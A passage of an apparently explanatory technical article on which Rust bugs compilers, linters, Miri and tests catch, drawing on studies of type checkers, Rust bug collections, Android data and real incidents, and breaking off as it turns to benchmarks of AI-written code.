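`to_byte(300)` returns 44. When `as` converts a whole number to a smaller type, it keeps only the lowest bits, which here means subtracting 256. The Rust Project's *Operator expressions* defines this result, so the program doesn't panic in any build. Floating-point numbers follow a different rule. Converting 300.0 to `u8` gives 255, the nearest value that fits, and converting "not a number", the result of calculations such as 0.0 / 0.0, gives 0.

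The compiler does refuse `let b: u8 = 300;`, because a lint compares numbers written directly in the code with the range of their type. 100 Exercises To Learn Rust's *Conversions, pt. 1* shows the same error for 255 in a type whose maximum is 127. The lint doesn't catch the conversion of `n`, which could have any value. The easiest tool to use here is Clippy, whose lint `cast_possible_truncation` flags the conversion once the programmer switches it on. corrode's *Pitfalls of Safe Rust*, a guide from a Rust consultancy, recommends treating that lint as an error and using `u8::try_from(n)` instead of `as`. That function returns a `Result`, so the program has to handle 300 explicitly.

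### Integer overflow

Arithmetic can also produce a number that doesn't fit:

```rust
fn total(price: u32, quantity: u32) -> u32 { price * quantity }
```

The type `u32` holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Multiplying a price of 50,000 cents by a quantity of 100,000 should give 5 billion, which is too large for a `u32`. By default, the program panics in a debug build, which programmers use during development. In a release build, the faster kind that users receive, the function returns 705,032,704, which is 5 billion minus $2^{32}$.

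The exact rule is in the Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe*. A build with debug assertions enabled must panic on overflow. Any other build may either panic or wrap, which means dropping the bits that don't fit and continuing with the rest. Overflow is therefore a program error but never undefined behaviour, whereas signed integer overflow in C is undefined. Dividing the smallest value of a signed type by −1 panics in every build, because the result would be one larger than the type can hold.

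`cargo test` makes a debug build by default, so the tests and the users may get different results from the same source code. A test with large enough numbers panics and exposes the bug, but if no test uses such numbers, users get a wrong total and no warning. Adding `overflow-checks = true` to the release settings makes both builds panic on overflow. According to corrode, the checks slow programs that do a lot of integer arithmetic by a few percent. A programmer can also write `price.checked_mul(quantity)`, which returns an `Option` that is empty if the multiplication overflows.

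### Broken rules of a library

Some library types have requirements that neither checker verifies. A `HashSet`, a collection without duplicates, stores each item according to its hash, a number calculated from the item's contents. The set works correctly only if equal items have equal hashes. Suppose a programmer defines two names as equal if they differ only in capitalization, but forgets to ignore capitalization when calculating the hash. The set can then hold both "Ana" and "ANA", and a search for one may miss the other.

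The Rust Project classifies this as a logic error. The program may return wrong results, panic or never finish, and its behaviour may vary from run to run, but it has no undefined behaviour. A test that adds both spellings and counts the items will usually reveal the mistake.

### Panics

A value may be missing when the programmer assumed it was there:

```rust
let ages = HashMap::from([("Ana", 31)]);
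let age = ages.get("Ben").unwrap();
```

A `HashMap` stores values under keys, and `get` returns an `Option` because the key may be absent. If the map `ages` has no entry for Ben, `ages.get("Ben").unwrap()` compiles but panics. Clippy's lint `unwrap_used` flags every `unwrap`, including those that can never fail. A programmer could avoid the warning by writing `ages.get("Ben").copied().unwrap_or(0)`. That program doesn't panic, but it gives Ben an age of 0, which may be harder to notice than a crash.

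`RefCell` is a container that applies the borrowing rules while the program runs instead of during compilation. It keeps track of the references to its contents and panics if a program asks for a mutable reference while another reference exists. Here is the earlier example of pushing to a vector, now with the vector in a `RefCell`:

```rust
let v = RefCell::new(vec![1, 2, 3]);
let first = v.borrow();
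v.borrow_mut().push(4);          // panics
println!("{}", first[0]);
```

Swapping the last two lines fixed the plain version but doesn't fix this one, because here `first` is a guard, like a `Mutex` guard. It counts as a reference until it goes out of scope, even if the program never uses it again. Any test that reaches the third line finds the error. In a larger program, though, the two borrows may be in different functions that call each other only for certain inputs.

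### An index instead of a reference

Programmers can avoid an error from the borrow checker by storing an item's position instead of a reference to it:

```rust
let mut queue = vec!["Ana", "Ben", "Cal"];
let next = 1;                    // Ben's position
queue.remove(0);
println!("{}", queue[next]);     // prints Cal
```

Removing Ana moves Ben to position 0 and Cal to position 1. If `next` were a reference to Ben's entry, the borrow checker would reject the call to `remove`, for the same reason it rejected `push`. But `next` is a plain number, which the borrow checker doesn't connect with the vector.

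The stale index can affect the program's logic as a use after free in C++ would, because it refers to a different item from the one the programmer meant. The memory stays valid throughout, so Miri reports nothing. If the queue had become shorter than `next`, the bounds check would have caused a panic and at least revealed the problem.

A test finds the mistake if it removes an item and then checks which name a lookup returns. Some libraries, such as slotmap, prevent the mistake by storing a version number with each position. Removing an item changes the version, so a lookup with the old version returns nothing.

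### Leaks

A ring of `Rc` pointers, like the one behind the Leakpocalypse, needs only two nodes:

```rust
struct Node { next: RefCell<Option<Rc<Node>>> }

let a = Rc::new(Node { next: RefCell::new(None) });
let b = Rc::new(Node { next: RefCell::new(Some(a.clone())) });
*a.next.borrow_mut() = Some(b.clone());
```

Each node has two owners, a variable and the other node. When the variables go out of scope, each reference count falls from 2 to 1 and stays there, so the program never releases the nodes. Its output is unaffected, so an ordinary test passes, but a server that did this for every request would eventually run out of memory. Miri reports the leak when the program ends. To fix it, the programmer can make one of the links a `Weak` pointer, which doesn't count as an owner.

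The Rust Project's *Leaking* explains why Rust permits leaks. The library function `mem::forget` takes a value and never runs its destructor, the clean-up code that normally runs when a value goes out of scope. Rust used to mark this function as unsafe. But safe code could also leak values, for example with a ring of `Rc` pointers, so the developers decided to treat leaks as safe.

Unsafe code can't rely on destructors to keep memory valid, because a program can skip them by calling `mem::forget`. The function `drain`, for example, removes a vector's items one at a time and leaves the vector available for reuse. Partway through, some places in the vector no longer hold valid items, and the draining operation's destructor tidies them up. If the library took no precautions, a program that called `mem::forget` at that point could read freed memory. So the library sets the vector's length to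 0 at the start and corrects it in the destructor. If a program skips the destructor, memory stays safe, but the vector is wrongly left empty and any items remaining in it leak.

A program can also waste memory by keeping data it doesn't need. The Rust Project gives the example of a program that fills a collection and then enters an endless loop that never uses it. The collection still has an owner, so Miri doesn't report a leak. A programmer would have to notice the memory use and decide that the program didn't need the data.

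### Deadlocks

A thread can wait forever for itself:

```rust
let m = Mutex::new(0);
let _first = m.lock().unwrap();
let _second = m.lock().unwrap(); // never returns
```

The guard `_first` holds the lock until it goes out of scope, which can't happen until the second call returns. corrode's *Rust Prevents Data Races, Not Race Conditions* includes a similar program that compiles without a warning and hangs. The Rust Project's documentation for `Mutex` doesn't specify whether the second call deadlocks or panics, but guarantees that it never returns. If it did return, the thread would have two mutable references to the same number.

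A test with a time limit finds this deadlock on the first run. A deadlock between two threads that take two locks in opposite orders is harder to catch. If one thread holds lock A and waits for B while the other holds B and waits for A, neither can continue, but this happens only if both take their first lock at about the same time. Docs.rs' *tracing_mutex* records the order in which threads take locks and panics when the orders form a cycle, so it can expose the problem even in a run where the threads don't block each other.

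### A race condition without a data race

Suppose an account holds 100 and two threads each try to withdraw 80. Only one withdrawal should succeed, leaving 20.

```rust
let balance = Mutex::new(100);

thread::scope(|s| {
    for _ in 0..2 {
        s.spawn(|| {
            let enough = *balance.lock().unwrap() >= 80;
            if enough {
                *balance.lock().unwrap() -= 80;
            }
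        });
    }
});

println!("{}", balance.into_inner().unwrap());
```

The function `thread::scope` starts the threads and waits for both to finish. Each thread locks the balance once to check it and a second time to change it. Since the program never stores the guards in variables, each lock opens again at the end of its statement. Between the check and the withdrawal, the other thread can take the lock:

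| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks: 100 is enough | | 100 |
| 2 | | checks: 100 is enough | 100 |
| 3 | withdraws 80 | | 20 |
| 4 | | withdraws 80 | −60 |

The program can print −60. Each thread checks the balance before it withdraws, so the two checks and two withdrawals can happen in six orders. In two of them, one thread withdraws before the other checks, so the second thread finds only 20 and withdraws nothing. In the other four, both checks come first and the balance ends at −60. These orders aren't equally likely. Starting a thread usually takes much longer than the few operations inside it, so the first thread will often finish before the second begins, and a test may pass many times before it fails.

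The program has no data race, because every access to the balance happens under the lock. A race condition is a broader kind of error, in which the correctness of the result depends on thread timing. According to the Rust Project's *Data Races and Race Conditions*, preventing race conditions in general is "mathematically impossible" for a program that doesn't control when its threads run, which includes ordinary programs running under an operating system.

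To fix the program, the thread keeps the lock from the check to the withdrawal:

```rust
let mut b = balance.lock().unwrap();
if *b >= 80 {
    *b -= 80;
}
```

The guard `b` now lasts until the end of the thread's code, so the second thread can't check the balance until the first has finished with it. The program always prints 20. Both versions use the same types and obey the same borrowing rules. They differ in how much work happens under one lock. Nothing in the code specifies which steps must happen together, so the compiler can't check that.

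Changing the balance to a `u32`, which can't be negative, doesn't remove the race. At step 4 the program would subtract 80 from 20 and overflow. A debug build would panic, and a release build with the default settings would leave the account with 4,294,967,236.

Data-race detectors don't help either, because the program has no data race. A more suitable tool is Loom, a Rust library that reruns a test under many orderings of its threads. The programmer has to use Loom's version of `Mutex` and assert in the test that the balance never falls below zero.

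Replacing the lock with an atomic number, which threads can read or change without a lock in operations that no other thread can interrupt, doesn't by itself solve the problem. corrode had four threads each add 1 to an atomic counter 100,000 times, using a separate read and write for each addition. Two threads could read the same number, add 1 and write the same result, losing one of the additions. The total should have been 400,000, but two runs gave 305,352 and 168,582. Using `fetch_add`, which reads, adds and writes in one operation, gave the right total every time.

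Rust's own standard library has had the same mistake, in the function `remove_dir_all`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. According to corrode, the function checked that a path was a directory and then deleted the contents in a separate step. Between the two steps, another program could replace the directory with a link to a different one, and the function would delete the files there instead. The corrected function opens the directory first and then works only with the directory it opened.

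A race condition can't violate memory safety in safe Rust, but it can when combined with unsafe code. In the Rust Project's example, one thread reads an index from a shared atomic integer while another thread adds 10 to it. If the program reads the index once and uses normal, bounds-checked indexing, the worst outcome is a panic. If it checks the index, reads it again and then uses an unsafe function that skips the bounds check, the index may have changed since the check, and the program can then read past the end of the vector.

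### Memory errors without unsafe code

*Counterexamples in Safe Rust* (Hassnain and Stanford, 2024) collects programs that violate memory safety without any unsafe code of their own and groups them into five patterns.

File access is the simplest method. One example uses `/proc/self/mem`, the Linux file for a program's own memory, to write past the end of a vector. It then changes the vector's recorded size so that an ordinary `vector[index]` passes the bounds check. Running other programs can have the same effect. Another example starts a debugger, attaches it to the running program and uses it to overwrite a number, though this needs administrator rights.

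Two examples exploit bugs in the compiler to give a short-lived reference the lifetime `'static`, as in issue 25860. The Rust developers have fixed both bugs, but Hassnain and Stanford counted 86 open soundness bugs in August 2024. The fourth pattern works because a Rust library can run code during a build. An example library installs a wrapper around the compiler. When the user next builds something, the wrapper changes the source file, compiles it, runs the result and restores the original file and its timestamps.

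The last pattern uses environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the system. The variable `PATH` lists the directories to search for programs. The example changes it so that the command `ls` runs an attacker's program. Since the 2024 edition of Rust, changing an environment variable has required an unsafe block.

Only the compiler bugs break the guarantee that sound rules are supposed to provide. The standard library's documentation explicitly excludes `/proc/self/mem`, because Rust's guarantee covers what a program does itself and not what something outside does to it. Like the compiler bugs, that file matters mainly when the code's author may be hostile.

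Hassnain and Stanford also ran their nine examples through five tools: Miri, a bug-finding tool called Rudra, and the verifiers Verus, Prusti and Flux, which try to prove that a program has certain properties. Miri detected three, including both lifetime bugs. None of the tools clearly detected the examples that use the operating system or the build process, and all five missed the wrapper around the compiler. Many other results were inconclusive because the tool didn't support something in the example.

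They then searched the 500 most downloaded Rust libraries and 500 random ones for public functions whose inputs could trigger one of the patterns. They found 16 examples of running commands in the popular libraries and 13 in the random ones. For environment variables the counts were 8 and 3, and for file access 3 and 4. They found no examples of the other two patterns. These functions are not necessarily bugs. One runs a command supplied by its caller to find out the version of the Rust compiler, as intended, and is dangerous only if the command comes from somebody untrustworthy. However, a malicious library called rustdecimal combined three of the patterns. When a program called one of its public functions, the library could download another program and run it.

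Systems that run other people's code face the same problem. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, by Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, examines research systems that rely on Rust to keep extensions from interfering with the rest of the software. In RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, an extension that might be considered safe could still corrupt data in the system's core.

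### Possible errors and common errors

A constructed example proves that an error is possible, and anyone can rerun it. One example is enough to refute the claim that Rust code is correct if it compiles. But the author wrote the example to fail, so it can't show how often programmers make the mistake by accident.

Bug collections suggest that memory errors rarely come from safe code alone. *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (2020) examined 186 memory-safety bugs, including all those in Rust's public vulnerability records up to the end of 2020. All but one, a compiler bug, required unsafe code. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) reports 114 bugs in 83 libraries that let a caller cause undefined behaviour through the library's safe functions. The researchers confirmed each bug by writing a program that made Miri report an error. Neither collection gives a rate for Rust code in general, because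 the bugs or libraries were selected for having a problem.

Errors that leave memory intact also occur in code that wasn't written as a demonstration. Rooney's *The compiler caught a lot. It didn't catch enough* describes a web scraping library of about 700 lines, most of it written by an AI model. The library compiled and passed its tests, but a second model reviewed it and found seven faults. If the user set the number of simultaneous downloads to 0, the program fetched nothing and stopped without an error. If a website answered every request with a server error, the library reported zero fetch errors.

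Rooney also found a type error in an example file, which passed text of one type to a function that required another. The default build missed the error because the file belonged to an optional feature that the build never included. Running `cargo check` with `--all-targets --all-features` exposed it. This is one project by a programmer who was still learning Rust, so it can't show how common such faults are either, but nobody introduced these faults deliberately.

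### Which check establishes which property

The table compares ways of checking the properties discussed so far. "Always" means the check rules out the error in every run, and "if triggered" means it detects the error only in a run where the error occurs. "Sometimes" means it can miss the error even then or, for a linter, that it recognises only some forms of the error. A dash means the compiler has already ruled out the error. A sanitizer is a set of checks built into a program to detect memory errors and data races while it runs.

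The entries for safe code assume that the conditions of Rust's guarantee hold, including that the unsafe code in every library is correct. The entries for tests assume that the test compares the output with the right answer.

| Property | Type checker | Borrow checker | Run-time check | Linter | Miri or sanitizer | Test | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations get the right kind of value | always | – | – | – | – | – | – |
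| No use after free in safe code | no | always | – | – | – | – | – |
| No data race in safe code | with borrow checker | with type checker | – | – | – | – | – |
| No memory error in unsafe code | no | no | no | sometimes | if triggered | sometimes | always |
| Index in range | no | no | if triggered | sometimes | no | if triggered | always |
| Value present at `unwrap` | no | no | if triggered | sometimes | no | if triggered | always |
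| No conflicting borrows of a `RefCell` | no | no | if triggered | no | no | if triggered | always |
| No integer overflow | no | no | if triggered and switched on | sometimes | no | if triggered | always |
| Cast keeps the number | no | no | no | sometimes | no | if triggered | always |
| No ring of `Rc` pointers left in memory | no | no | no | no | if triggered | no | always |
| No deadlock | no | no | with an added library | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | always |
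| Check and withdrawal happen as one step | no | no | no | no | no | sometimes | always |
| Stored index still leads to the intended item | no | no | no | no | no | if triggered | always |
| Arguments in the intended order | no | no | no | no | no | if triggered | always |

The last column applies only if someone has stated the property formally and proved it, which can take a great deal of work. Rust's standard library has about 34,000 functions, and *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an effort, open to outside contributors since November 2024, to prove with four verification tools that the library has no undefined behaviour. Even if completed, such a proof would cover only the memory errors in the table. A proof about the bank account would also need a statement that the balance must never fall below zero.

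## Studies of human-written software: which bugs compilers catch

Researchers can estimate how many real bugs a compiler can catch by taking known bugs from existing projects and checking whether the compiler would have reported them.

### Adding types to old bugs

JavaScript and Python code can run without type declarations, so programmers have introduced many bugs in these languages without using a type checker. A researcher can take one of those bugs, add types to the code from before the fix, and see whether a type checker reports an error.

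Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), did this for JavaScript. They drew 400 bugs at random from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using bug reports that were linked to a repair. The bugs came from 398 projects with a median size of 1,736 lines. The two checkers were Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. One of their examples is:

```javascript
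function addNumbers(x, y) { return x + y; }
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

JavaScript turns the 3 into text and joins it to the "0", so the program prints 30. The repair replaces `"0"` with `0`, which shows that the programmer meant to add two numbers. If the researchers declare `x` and `y` as numbers, both checkers report an error in the call.

Any bug could be counted as detected if the types were badly chosen, because a wrong type, such as a boolean for the sum of two numbers, causes an error even in a correct program. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to add only types that would also fit the correct program, and used `any` for variables whose type was hard to work out. They allowed ten minutes per bug, then returned to the 18 that were still undecided and spent as long as they needed.

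Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they detected 63, so they caught mostly the same ones. Deciding whether a checker detected a bug depended on human judgement, but when all three researchers independently assessed 80 of the bugs, they were unanimous on 86% of the verdicts.

Of the 337 bugs that neither checker detected, 186 were in a general category for code that didn't do what the specification required. That category and narrower ones for errors in implementing the specification, such as wrong conditions, made up 78% of the undetected bugs. The second-largest single category was text with the wrong contents, such as an incorrect web address. A type checker usually can't catch these bugs, because correct and incorrect addresses are both text.

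The result also depends on the type system. TypeScript 2.0 added an option that lets a variable hold `null`, one of JavaScript's values for something missing, only if its type allows it. With this option, the checker detected 22 more of the bugs than version 1.8, an increase of 58%. Rust applies a similar rule to every program through its `Option` type.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with mypy, a type checker for Python, in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*. They sampled 400 bug reports from 210 projects, all from 2015 to 2018 and with repairs that changed Python code. A bug counted as caught only if the added types produced an error in the faulty version and none in the repaired one.

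Mypy caught 43 of the 400 reported bugs, or 11%. But many of the reports did not describe faults. Some were requests for new features or better performance that somebody had labelled as bugs. Of the 219 reports that did describe faults, mypy caught 33, or 15%. The 15% figure is the better one to compare with the JavaScript result, because Gao and colleagues had already discarded changes that only added features. Missing values again accounted for the most detected bugs, 14 of the 43. One weakness is that 101 of the 400 reports came from a single project, Ansible, a tool for managing servers.

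Both studies gave the checker an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The researchers had seen the fix, so they knew which lines to annotate and what the code was meant to do. A programmer would have had to declare suitable types before anyone knew about the bug, and then act on the checker's error. Gao and colleagues state that their figure assumes developers annotate the whole program and fix every type error.

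Analysis tools can miss even bugs that are plainly type errors. In *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, Oh and Oh (2024) collected 68 real type errors from 20 open-source projects. Existing tools together detected 16 of them. Oh and Oh designed a new tool after studying these same errors, and it detected 34.

### Bugs that never reach a repository

Gao et al. and Khan et al. nevertheless regard 15% as a lower bound, mainly because they could study only public bugs. These are the bugs left after whatever checks the programmer made before sharing the code, which usually include running it and often a colleague's review. Such checks remove some kinds of mistakes more than others.

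Suppose a programmer working without a type checker makes 100 mistakes, 50 of them type errors. Many type errors crash the program as soon as it reaches the faulty line, so running the code a few times exposes 45 of the 50. The same runs expose only 20 of the other 50 mistakes, because mistakes such as a wrong total don't crash the program. The programmer fixes the exposed mistakes and publishes code with 5 type errors and 30 other bugs. A researcher who studies this repository will conclude that a type checker could have caught 5 of the 35 bugs, or 14%, although it could have caught half of the original mistakes.

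This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed a selection. The share of mistakes that compilers catch while programmers are writing code is hard to measure, because doing so would require recording what programmers do in their editors.

The 45 early type errors matter for estimating how much time a checker saves, because the programmer had to find each one by running the code. They matter much less for estimating the share of bugs a checker keeps from users, because testing would have removed them anyway. In the example, that share is close to 14%.

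The method doesn't work for Rust. Any bug in a Rust program that people use has already passed the compiler, so the compiler's share of public bugs would always be zero. Researchers can only study the bugs that remain.

### What remains in Rust projects

In *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (2020), Qin, Chen and colleagues examined 70 memory-safety bugs and 100 concurrency bugs (errors in how threads work together). Most came from five large programs: the browser engine Servo, the operating systems Redox and Tock, the database TiKV and the blockchain program Parity Ethereum. The rest came from five widely used libraries and two public vulnerability databases. At least two of the researchers examined each bug.

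For each memory bug, they recorded where the programmer made the mistake, which they inferred from the location of the fix, and where the invalid memory operation happened.

| Mistake in | Memory error in | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| safe code | safe code | 1 |
| safe code | unsafe code | 31 |
| unsafe code | unsafe code | 23 |
| unsafe code | safe code | 15 |

The single bug that involved only safe code came from Rust 0.3, an early version, and the compiler now rejects that pattern. All the others involved unsafe code, as the theory predicts, but in 31 of them the mistake was in safe code. For example, in 17 of the 21 buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, safe code calculated a wrong size or index, and unsafe code then used it without an effective check. Reviewing only the unsafe blocks would therefore miss the cause of many memory bugs.

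By contrast, 84 of the 100 concurrency bugs were in safe code. In 59 of the 100, threads waited for something that never came, and all 59 mistakes were in safe code. In the other 41, the threads could finish but produced a wrong result, and 25 of those were in safe code.

Locking the same data twice was the most common way to get stuck, with 30 cases. A bug in TiKV, slightly simplified here, shows why these are hard to see:

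```rust
match connect(client.read().unwrap().m) {
    Ok(_) => {
        let mut inner = client.write().unwrap();   // never returns
        inner.m = mbrs;
    }
    Err(_) => {}
}
```

The variable `client` holds its data behind an `RwLock`, which admits many readers or one writer. The first line takes the lock for reading, passes the field `m` to `connect`, and uses `match` to branch on the result. Under Rust's lifetime rules, the temporary guard from `read` lasts until the end of the `match`, even though the reading appears to finish on the first line. The call to `write` therefore waits for its own thread to release the read lock. The fix moves the call to `connect` onto its own line and stores the result in a variable, so that the guard is dropped before the `match` begins.

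The ownership rules worked as designed in this bug. Locks are released automatically, so a programmer can't forget to release one, but this programmer misjudged when the release would happen. The projects' developers fixed this bug and 20 others by changing the lifetime of a guard. Qin and colleagues suggest that editors should show programmers where each lock is released.

Another bug, in Parity Ethereum, has the same structure as the one that lets two threads overdraw a bank account. A function was supposed to hand out only one seal, a kind of approval, at a time. It checked a shared flag to see whether a seal was already out, then set the flag in a separate step. Two threads could both check the flag before either set it, and both would receive a seal. The fix combined the two steps into one that no other thread can interrupt.

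Existing tools helped little, and Clippy found none of the collected bugs. Qin and colleagues wrote two detectors, one for use after free and one for double locking. Together, the detectors found ten previously unknown bugs in the programs under study.

The main weakness of this study is how the researchers found the bugs. Besides using vulnerability databases, they searched the projects' histories for words such as "use-after-free" and "deadlock", so they would seldom have found bugs such as swapped arguments or wrong totals. The counts can't show what share of all Rust bugs are memory errors, or how many bugs there are per line of code. The results also depend heavily on one project, Parity Ethereum, which had 34 of the 59 bugs in which threads got stuck.

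The 186 memory-safety bugs that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected include every such bug in Rust software that had a CVE, an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, by the end of 2020. They concluded that memory-safety bugs in Rust require unsafe code, as the language is meant to guarantee. Their conclusion doesn't extend to all Rust bugs, or even all Rust vulnerabilities, because they left out panics and attacks that merely make a program stop, and didn't consider ordinary logic errors.

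### Android: vulnerabilities and rollbacks

Bug collections don't include how much code worked, so they can't be used to calculate a bug rate. Google can calculate one for Android, which contains large amounts of code in both Rust and older languages.

In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety problems had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The data cover changes to Google's own code and to outside open-source code, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other vulnerabilities became more common.

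Google also puts the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in its Rust code at a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. The two codebases differ in more than language. Google's strategy focuses on using safer languages for new code, and attackers and researchers have had years longer to search the old code. These differences could change the ratio considerably, but they would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap, and the lower density in Rust agrees with the theory and the bug collections.

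*Rust in Android* describes CVE-2025-48530, a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code that was found before release. Over 80% of Android's vulnerabilities are now unrelated to memory safety, so Rust's ownership rules wouldn't have prevented them.

Vulnerabilities are only one kind of bug. The rollback rate, the share of changes that developers undo after adding them to the shared code, is the closest figure to a measure of general correctness. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes have a rollback rate four times lower than C++ changes and spend 25% less time in code review. All these changes had presumably compiled, so the difference suggests that compiling is better evidence of correctness in Rust than in C++.

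It is less clear why developers undo Rust changes less often. They may undo a change because it crashes, slows the phone down, breaks another component or computes the wrong result. Rust's checks could lower the overall rate of undone changes by reducing crashes, even if wrong results stayed as common as before.

The kind of work also matters, because a change to a new component can break fewer existing callers than a change deep inside code that other teams have relied on for a decade. Programmers who choose to learn Rust may also be more careful or more experienced than average. Comparing changes of similar size by people who write both languages would remove part of this problem, but a team might still use each language for different tasks.

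Some of the fourfold difference plausibly reflects fewer logic errors. Rust requires programmers to handle missing values, which were a leading source of detectable bugs in the JavaScript and Python studies. But the rollback figure alone doesn't establish this. Google would need to sort the rollbacks by cause, or assign similar tasks to the two languages at random.

### An outage at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the internet, caused websites around the world to show error pages. A panic in a Rust program contributed to the failure.

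Cloudflare (2025) traced the start of the outage to a change in database permissions. Its Bot Management system scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, using a file of "features", the properties of a request that go into the score. After the change, the query that built this file also picked up entries from a second part of the database, which made the file much larger than usual. Cloudflare then sent the file to all the machines in its network.

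According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the program that read the file reserved memory for 200 features and did not accept more. About 60 were in normal use, so the limit had looked generous. This time, the code that loaded the file returned a `Result` containing an error. The calling code used `unwrap` on it, so the thread panicked and users received server errors. Willison (2025) quotes the panic message, which reports a call to `Result::unwrap()` "on an Err value".

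Rust's guarantee allows panics, so this one does not contradict it. The program could have logged the error and continued with the previous file. Choosing between that and a panic requires knowing what the service is for, and the compiler had no way to determine that this program should keep running.

The call to `unwrap` was only one cause. The query also returned the wrong rows, and the file went to every machine without an adequate check on its size. A test with an oversized file would have exposed the panic, but somebody had to think of that case first. This bug would fall outside the study by Xu and colleagues, because a panic isn't a memory error.

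### The first CVE in Linux's Rust code

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-68260, followed in December 2025. Unlike the Cloudflare failure, it was a memory error. It was in the Rust version of Binder, which Android programs use to exchange messages.

Binder keeps lists in which each entry has pointers to its neighbours. Removing an entry requires changing those pointers, which Binder did in an unsafe block. The operation is valid only if no other thread is changing the same pointers. In a comment above the block, the programmer reasoned that an entry was always either in its own node's list, which a lock protected, or in no list.

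The function that released a node broke this assumption. It took the lock, moved all the entries to a temporary list, released the lock, and then worked through the temporary list. Meanwhile, a second thread could take the lock and try to remove an entry that was now in the temporary list. The two threads would then change the same pointers at once, which could corrupt memory and crash the kernel. The kernel developers changed the release function to take entries from the original list one at a time, and did not change the unsafe line.

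In the largest category in the table of memory bugs, the mistake is in safe code and its effect is in unsafe code. In one such bug, the programmer had overlooked one function when writing the argument for the unsafe block.

### Experiments with programmers

Bug collections and company figures cannot separate the effect of a checker from the choices of the people who use it. Researchers can address this with a controlled experiment, in which they decide who gets the checker.

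In an early experiment, Prechelt and Tichy (1998) had 34 people in four groups write C programs with or without type checking, as Gao and colleagues describe it. The type checker compared the arguments of each function call with the types the function expected. Programs written with it contained fewer mismatched arguments when participants handed them in. This is evidence that the check reduces the errors it targets, but wrong arguments are only one kind of mistake.

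Stefan Hanenberg ran a much longer experiment, published in 2010, with 49 students. He designed a programming language for the experiment in two versions, one with a static type system and one without. The students wrote a parser for a simplified form of Java. Hanenberg measured how long they took to write the first part of the program and how many tests the parser passed. The type system had no significant positive effect on either.

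The second measure is unusually relevant here because passing tests is closer to correctness than compiling is. But the students were new to the language, which nobody outside the experiment used, and each worked on one fairly small program. A type system may help more when a team returns to a large program a year later.

Later experiments support part of that idea. Khan and colleagues summarise several:

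- Stuchlik and Hanenberg compared Java with Groovy, a related language with optional types, using 21 participants. Small tasks went faster in Groovy, and larger tasks showed no difference.
- Hanenberg and others found in 2014 that static types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors. They found no difference for semantic errors, in which the code is well typed but does the wrong thing.
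- Fischer and Hanenberg found in 2015 that participants finished tasks faster in TypeScript than in JavaScript.

The last result might only mean that TypeScript users typed less, because editors can suggest the rest of a line more accurately when they know the types. Fischer and Hanenberg tested this by varying the language and the suggestions separately. *To Type or Not to Type* (2021), a review of software research from It Will Never Work in Theory, concludes that the suggestions didn't account for the benefit.

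The 2014 result on semantic errors matches the bug studies best. Gao and colleagues found that most undetected bugs were failures to implement the specification, and in the 2014 experiment types didn't help people fix that sort of error. But most of these experiments measured time rather than the number of bugs left at the end, and many participants in such work are students, because professional programmers are expensive to recruit.

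### Languages and bugs on GitHub

In 2014, Ray and others analysed 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages to see whether the number of bugs was related to the language. They estimated the number of bugs by counting changes that appeared to be bug fixes. They reported a significant association between code quality and languages with strong, static typing.

Berger and others re-analysed the study in 2019. They found that some of the changes it had counted as bug fixes weren't, and that some combinations of language and project type had very little data. Khan and colleagues report that after Berger and others corrected for such problems, the number of languages with a statistically significant result fell from 11 to 4.

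The 2014 study is therefore weak support for the claim that statically typed programs have fewer bugs. Type systems may still have an effect, since a modest one can fail to reach significance in noisy data. Even perfect counting wouldn't have settled the question, because people choose languages for particular purposes. A language popular for small scripts will have different programmers, deadlines and testing habits from one popular for databases, whatever its type system.

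### From human code to AI-written code

The retrospective studies, the Rust bug collections and the experiments all show that static checks work well against the errors they target but miss most specification errors. Their results differ on how much this improves software overall. Other explanations are hardest to rule out in the broadest studies, those of whole languages and of rollbacks.

Rust's memory-safety guarantee applies to a program no matter who wrote it, but the rates in this research depend on which mistakes people make and on what happens to the code before researchers count the mistakes.

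AI models may make a different mix of mistakes than human programmers do. A compiler could catch far more than 15% of the mistakes made by a model that often calls functions that don't exist, but it would catch few from a model whose mistakes are mostly misunderstandings of the task. The share could also change from one version of a model to the next, even with the same compiler.

Gao and colleagues studied mistakes that had survived the programmer's own checks and often a review. Code tested straight from a model still contains the mistakes that those steps would have removed, so a higher share of compile errors wouldn't show that the model is worse than a person at the underlying task. A fair comparison would need human code that its author had not yet run.

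Programmers and AI agents both revise their code in response to compiler errors. An error about a possibly missing value can lead a programmer who knows what the function is for to consider what the program should do when the value is missing. It can also lead them to add `unwrap`, which satisfies the compiler but makes the program panic in that case. The bug studies cover only the bugs that remained after people made such choices, and an AI system that keeps editing until the build succeeds may choose differently.

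## Benchmarks of AI-written code: compile rates against test results

A benchmark gives an AI model a fixed set of programming tasks and scores the code it writes. Some benchmarks record both whether each program compiles and whether it passes tests, so researchers can compare the compile rate, which is the share of programs that compile, with the share that pass the tests. Unlike collections of public bugs, these benchmarks include programs that never compiled.

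### Checking a translation while the model writes it

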